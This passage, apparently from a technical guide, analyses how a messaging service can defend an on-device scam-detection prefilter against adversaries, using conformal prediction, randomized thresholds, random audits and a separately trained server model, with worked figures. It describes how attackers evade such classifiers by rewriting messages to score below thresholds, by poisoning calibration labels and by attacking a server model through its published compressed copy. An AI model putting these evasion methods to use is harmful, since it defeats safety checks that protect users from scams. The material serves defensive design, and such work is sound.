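where C again counts combinations. For a 20-word message and selections of five words, the probability is 55% if the attacker changes two words, 1.6% if they change ten and zero if they change them all. The proof thus has nothing left to work with when someone rewrites the whole message.

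These methods are more useful to an operator whose prefilter checks images, since an attacker may want to keep a picture looking the same. Even there, a less demanding option is to keep the ordinary threshold and compute how high its miss rate could rise. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* shows how to do this for every size of change at once, with a chosen confidence. The calculation needs labelled items that were not used for calibration, because reusing the calibration set leads to an error that the paper found in two earlier guarantees.

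Attackers may also tamper with the calibration set, for example by getting false reports accepted as confirmed scams. Zargarbashi and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that changing one label in a small calibration set cut coverage from 89.7% to 87.2%, and changing two cut it to 85.9%. A threshold that allowed for the false labels restored 90% coverage, but the average prediction set grew from 1.41 labels to about 1.6. If a prefilter's threshold is the fifth-lowest of 199 scores, five false labels could push it close to zero, so people should check the lowest-scoring calibration messages especially carefully.

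### Random thresholds

An operator can also make the threshold unpredictable. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) models this as a game. The attacker chooses among versions of an attack, earns a reward R that depends on the version, and incurs a penalty c if the classifier flags it. The defender chooses a classifier and loses money on successful attacks and false alarms. Neither player sees the other's choice in advance.

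Dritsoula and colleagues find that the defender has to randomize. Against a fixed rule, the attacker picks the most rewarding attack that passes, and the defender then wants to change the rule. In a stable outcome, the defender draws at random from a small group of thresholds on the attacker's reward, rather than on how suspicious the item looks to an ordinary classifier. The attacker responds by imitating only the most rewarding forms of normal behaviour.

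The defender should weight the thresholds so that a scammer gains nothing by being bolder. Suppose a bolder version of a scam earns 30 units more than a cautious one, and being caught carries a penalty of 100 units. The extra reward is cancelled out if the bolder version is 30 percentage points more likely to be caught, so the defender should draw a threshold between the two versions 30% of the time. This model assumes that attackers keep their reward even when caught, as with a malicious app that earns money before a store removes it. A service that blocks a scam before anyone reads it also takes away the reward, so it would need different weights.

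In the messaging service, the phones could use a threshold of 0.010 for half of all messages and 0.002 for the other half. The rental offer that scores 0.007 would then go to the server half the time instead of never. In ordinary traffic, however, the phones would escalate more messages and catch slightly fewer harmful ones than with a fixed threshold of 0.0056. They would escalate 25,000 messages a day on average, 925 of them harmful, compared with 24,000 and 930 for the fixed threshold.

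This defence fails if the scammer can write a version of the offer that scores below the whole range and persuades almost as many people. Randomizing then raises the operator's costs but barely affects the scammer's income. A version that scores 0.0015, for example, is under both thresholds, so the phones never escalate it, whichever threshold they draw.

In game-theoretic terms, a threshold on the model's score limits the attacker's reward only if lower-scoring scams earn less. The operator can tie escalation more closely to that reward by basing some escalations on features the scam needs to make money, such as a request for payment from a sender who isn't in the user's contacts.

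### Random audits

Random audits send some messages to the server whatever their score. This amounts to using a random threshold that is occasionally zero, so an attacker cannot word a message to score below every possible threshold. The audits described earlier for estimating the miss rate therefore also work as a defence.

If the phones audit each message independently with probability q, the chance that n messages all escape is

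(1 − q)ⁿ.

At an audit rate of 1%, an attacker who sends 100 scam messages has a 37% chance that all of them go undetected, and one who sends 300 has a 5% chance. These figures assume that the server recognises every scam it checks. If it recognises 90%, the chance for 300 messages rises to 6.6%.

Audits work best when one detection can stop a whole campaign, for instance because the service closes the sender's account and removes similar messages. They deter a sender only if being caught is expensive. If 1% of messages are audited and the server recognises 90% of scams, each scam message has a 0.9% chance of being caught. A scammer who earns one unit per message profits unless each detection costs them more than about 111 units. New accounts are often cheap, so removing all of a campaign's messages may matter more than closing the account.

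Someone who sends a single carefully written message to one person has a 99% chance of avoiding the audit, and no practical audit rate would lower that chance much.

The sender must not be able to predict or influence the draw. Some software decides by applying a fixed formula to the message's content, so an attacker who has copied the app can compute the result before sending anything. The recipient's phone should make a fresh random draw after the message arrives. A draw on the phone, like the check itself, doesn't protect against the phone's owner.

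### A separate second stage

Improving the server model doesn't help catch scams that score below the threshold unless audits or other triggers send some of them to the server. Useful triggers don't depend on the message's wording, such as a new account writing to hundreds of strangers, a link to a recently registered website, or a user report. The server can also use information that the sender can't rewrite, such as a site's reputation, which Chrome's scam check uses.

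The server may fail on the same messages as the phones. Its 90% catch rate applies only to ordinary harmful messages. If it recognises only 30% of messages written to fool the phone model, a 1% audit rate catches just 0.3% of them, and the probability that 300 such messages all escape detection is 41% instead of 6.6%.

The risk is greatest when the phone model is a compressed copy of the server model. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that attackers can use a published compressed model to attack its full-size parent much more easily, and that the effect grew as the two models became more similar. Distillation creates a similar conflict, because a student that imitates the server closely is a better prefilter but is also more useful for finding the server's mistakes.

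Researchers disagree about how well attacks carry over between versions of a model at different precisions. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moëllic and Dutertre, 2019) found that they carried over poorly. *Properties that allow or prohibit transferability of adversarial attacks among quantized networks* (Shrestha and Großmann, 2024) found that this depended on the type of attack. A hardware study from 2026 found strong transfer.

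The disagreement matters little for the choice of defence. An operator who wrongly assumes that attacks transfer poorly loses protection, whereas the opposite mistake only adds an unnecessary precaution. Quantizing the server model differently from the phone model is therefore not a substitute for training a separate one.

Separate training doesn't guarantee different mistakes either, since two models can learn the same weaknesses from the same data. The operator can check for shared weaknesses by testing the server model on scams that testers rewrote to fool the phone model. If the server model catches 90% of ordinary scams but only 60% of the rewritten ones, the operator should use the lower figure when planning audits.

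### Choosing for the messaging service

The test with rewritten scams measures how far the logits fall and how many of the rewritten messages the server catches, and the choice depends on both.

If most rewritten scams still score above 0.002, it is worth lowering the escalation threshold from 0.0056 to 0.002 as a safety margin. In ordinary traffic, the 6,000 messages a day that score between those values include only 20 harmful ones, too few to justify the checks. If one missed harmful message counts as much as 200 escalations and the checks catch 90% of harmful messages, the band must contain about 34 harmful messages to justify checking it. An extra 14 disguised scams a day in that band would therefore be enough to justify the lower threshold. The operator would need server capacity for 30,000 checks a day.

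If the rewritten scams score far below 0.002, the operator should put money into audits and triggers instead. Until the service has more capacity, each audit displaces an escalated message that has at least a 1% chance of being harmful. The table assumes that the campaign's messages score below every threshold, that the server recognises 90% of them, and that the service stops the campaign at the first detection.

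| Audits a day | Average number of campaign messages up to the first detection | Ordinary harmful messages that the server no longer catches each day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,090 | at least 9 |
| 5,000 | 220 | at least 45 |
| 10,000 | 110 | at least 90 |

Increasing audits from 1,000 to 5,000 saves about 870 messages per campaign but loses at least 36 ordinary catches a day, so it is worthwhile only if a new campaign of this kind starts at least every 24 days. Increasing them from 5,000 to 10,000 saves another 110 messages but loses at least 45 more catches a day, so campaigns would have to start every two or three days. For most services, an audit rate of 1% is too high. If the server recognises only 30% of the disguised messages, the numbers in the middle column triple, and training a separate server model may be a better use of money than more audits.

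A random threshold is worth trying only if the testers' lower-scoring versions are clearly less persuasive. Certified methods are worth considering if the service later screens images for small alterations, but not for its text messages. Against a scammer who writes to one person at a time, the service has to rely mainly on triggers, such as an unknown sender's request for money, and on reports from recipients.
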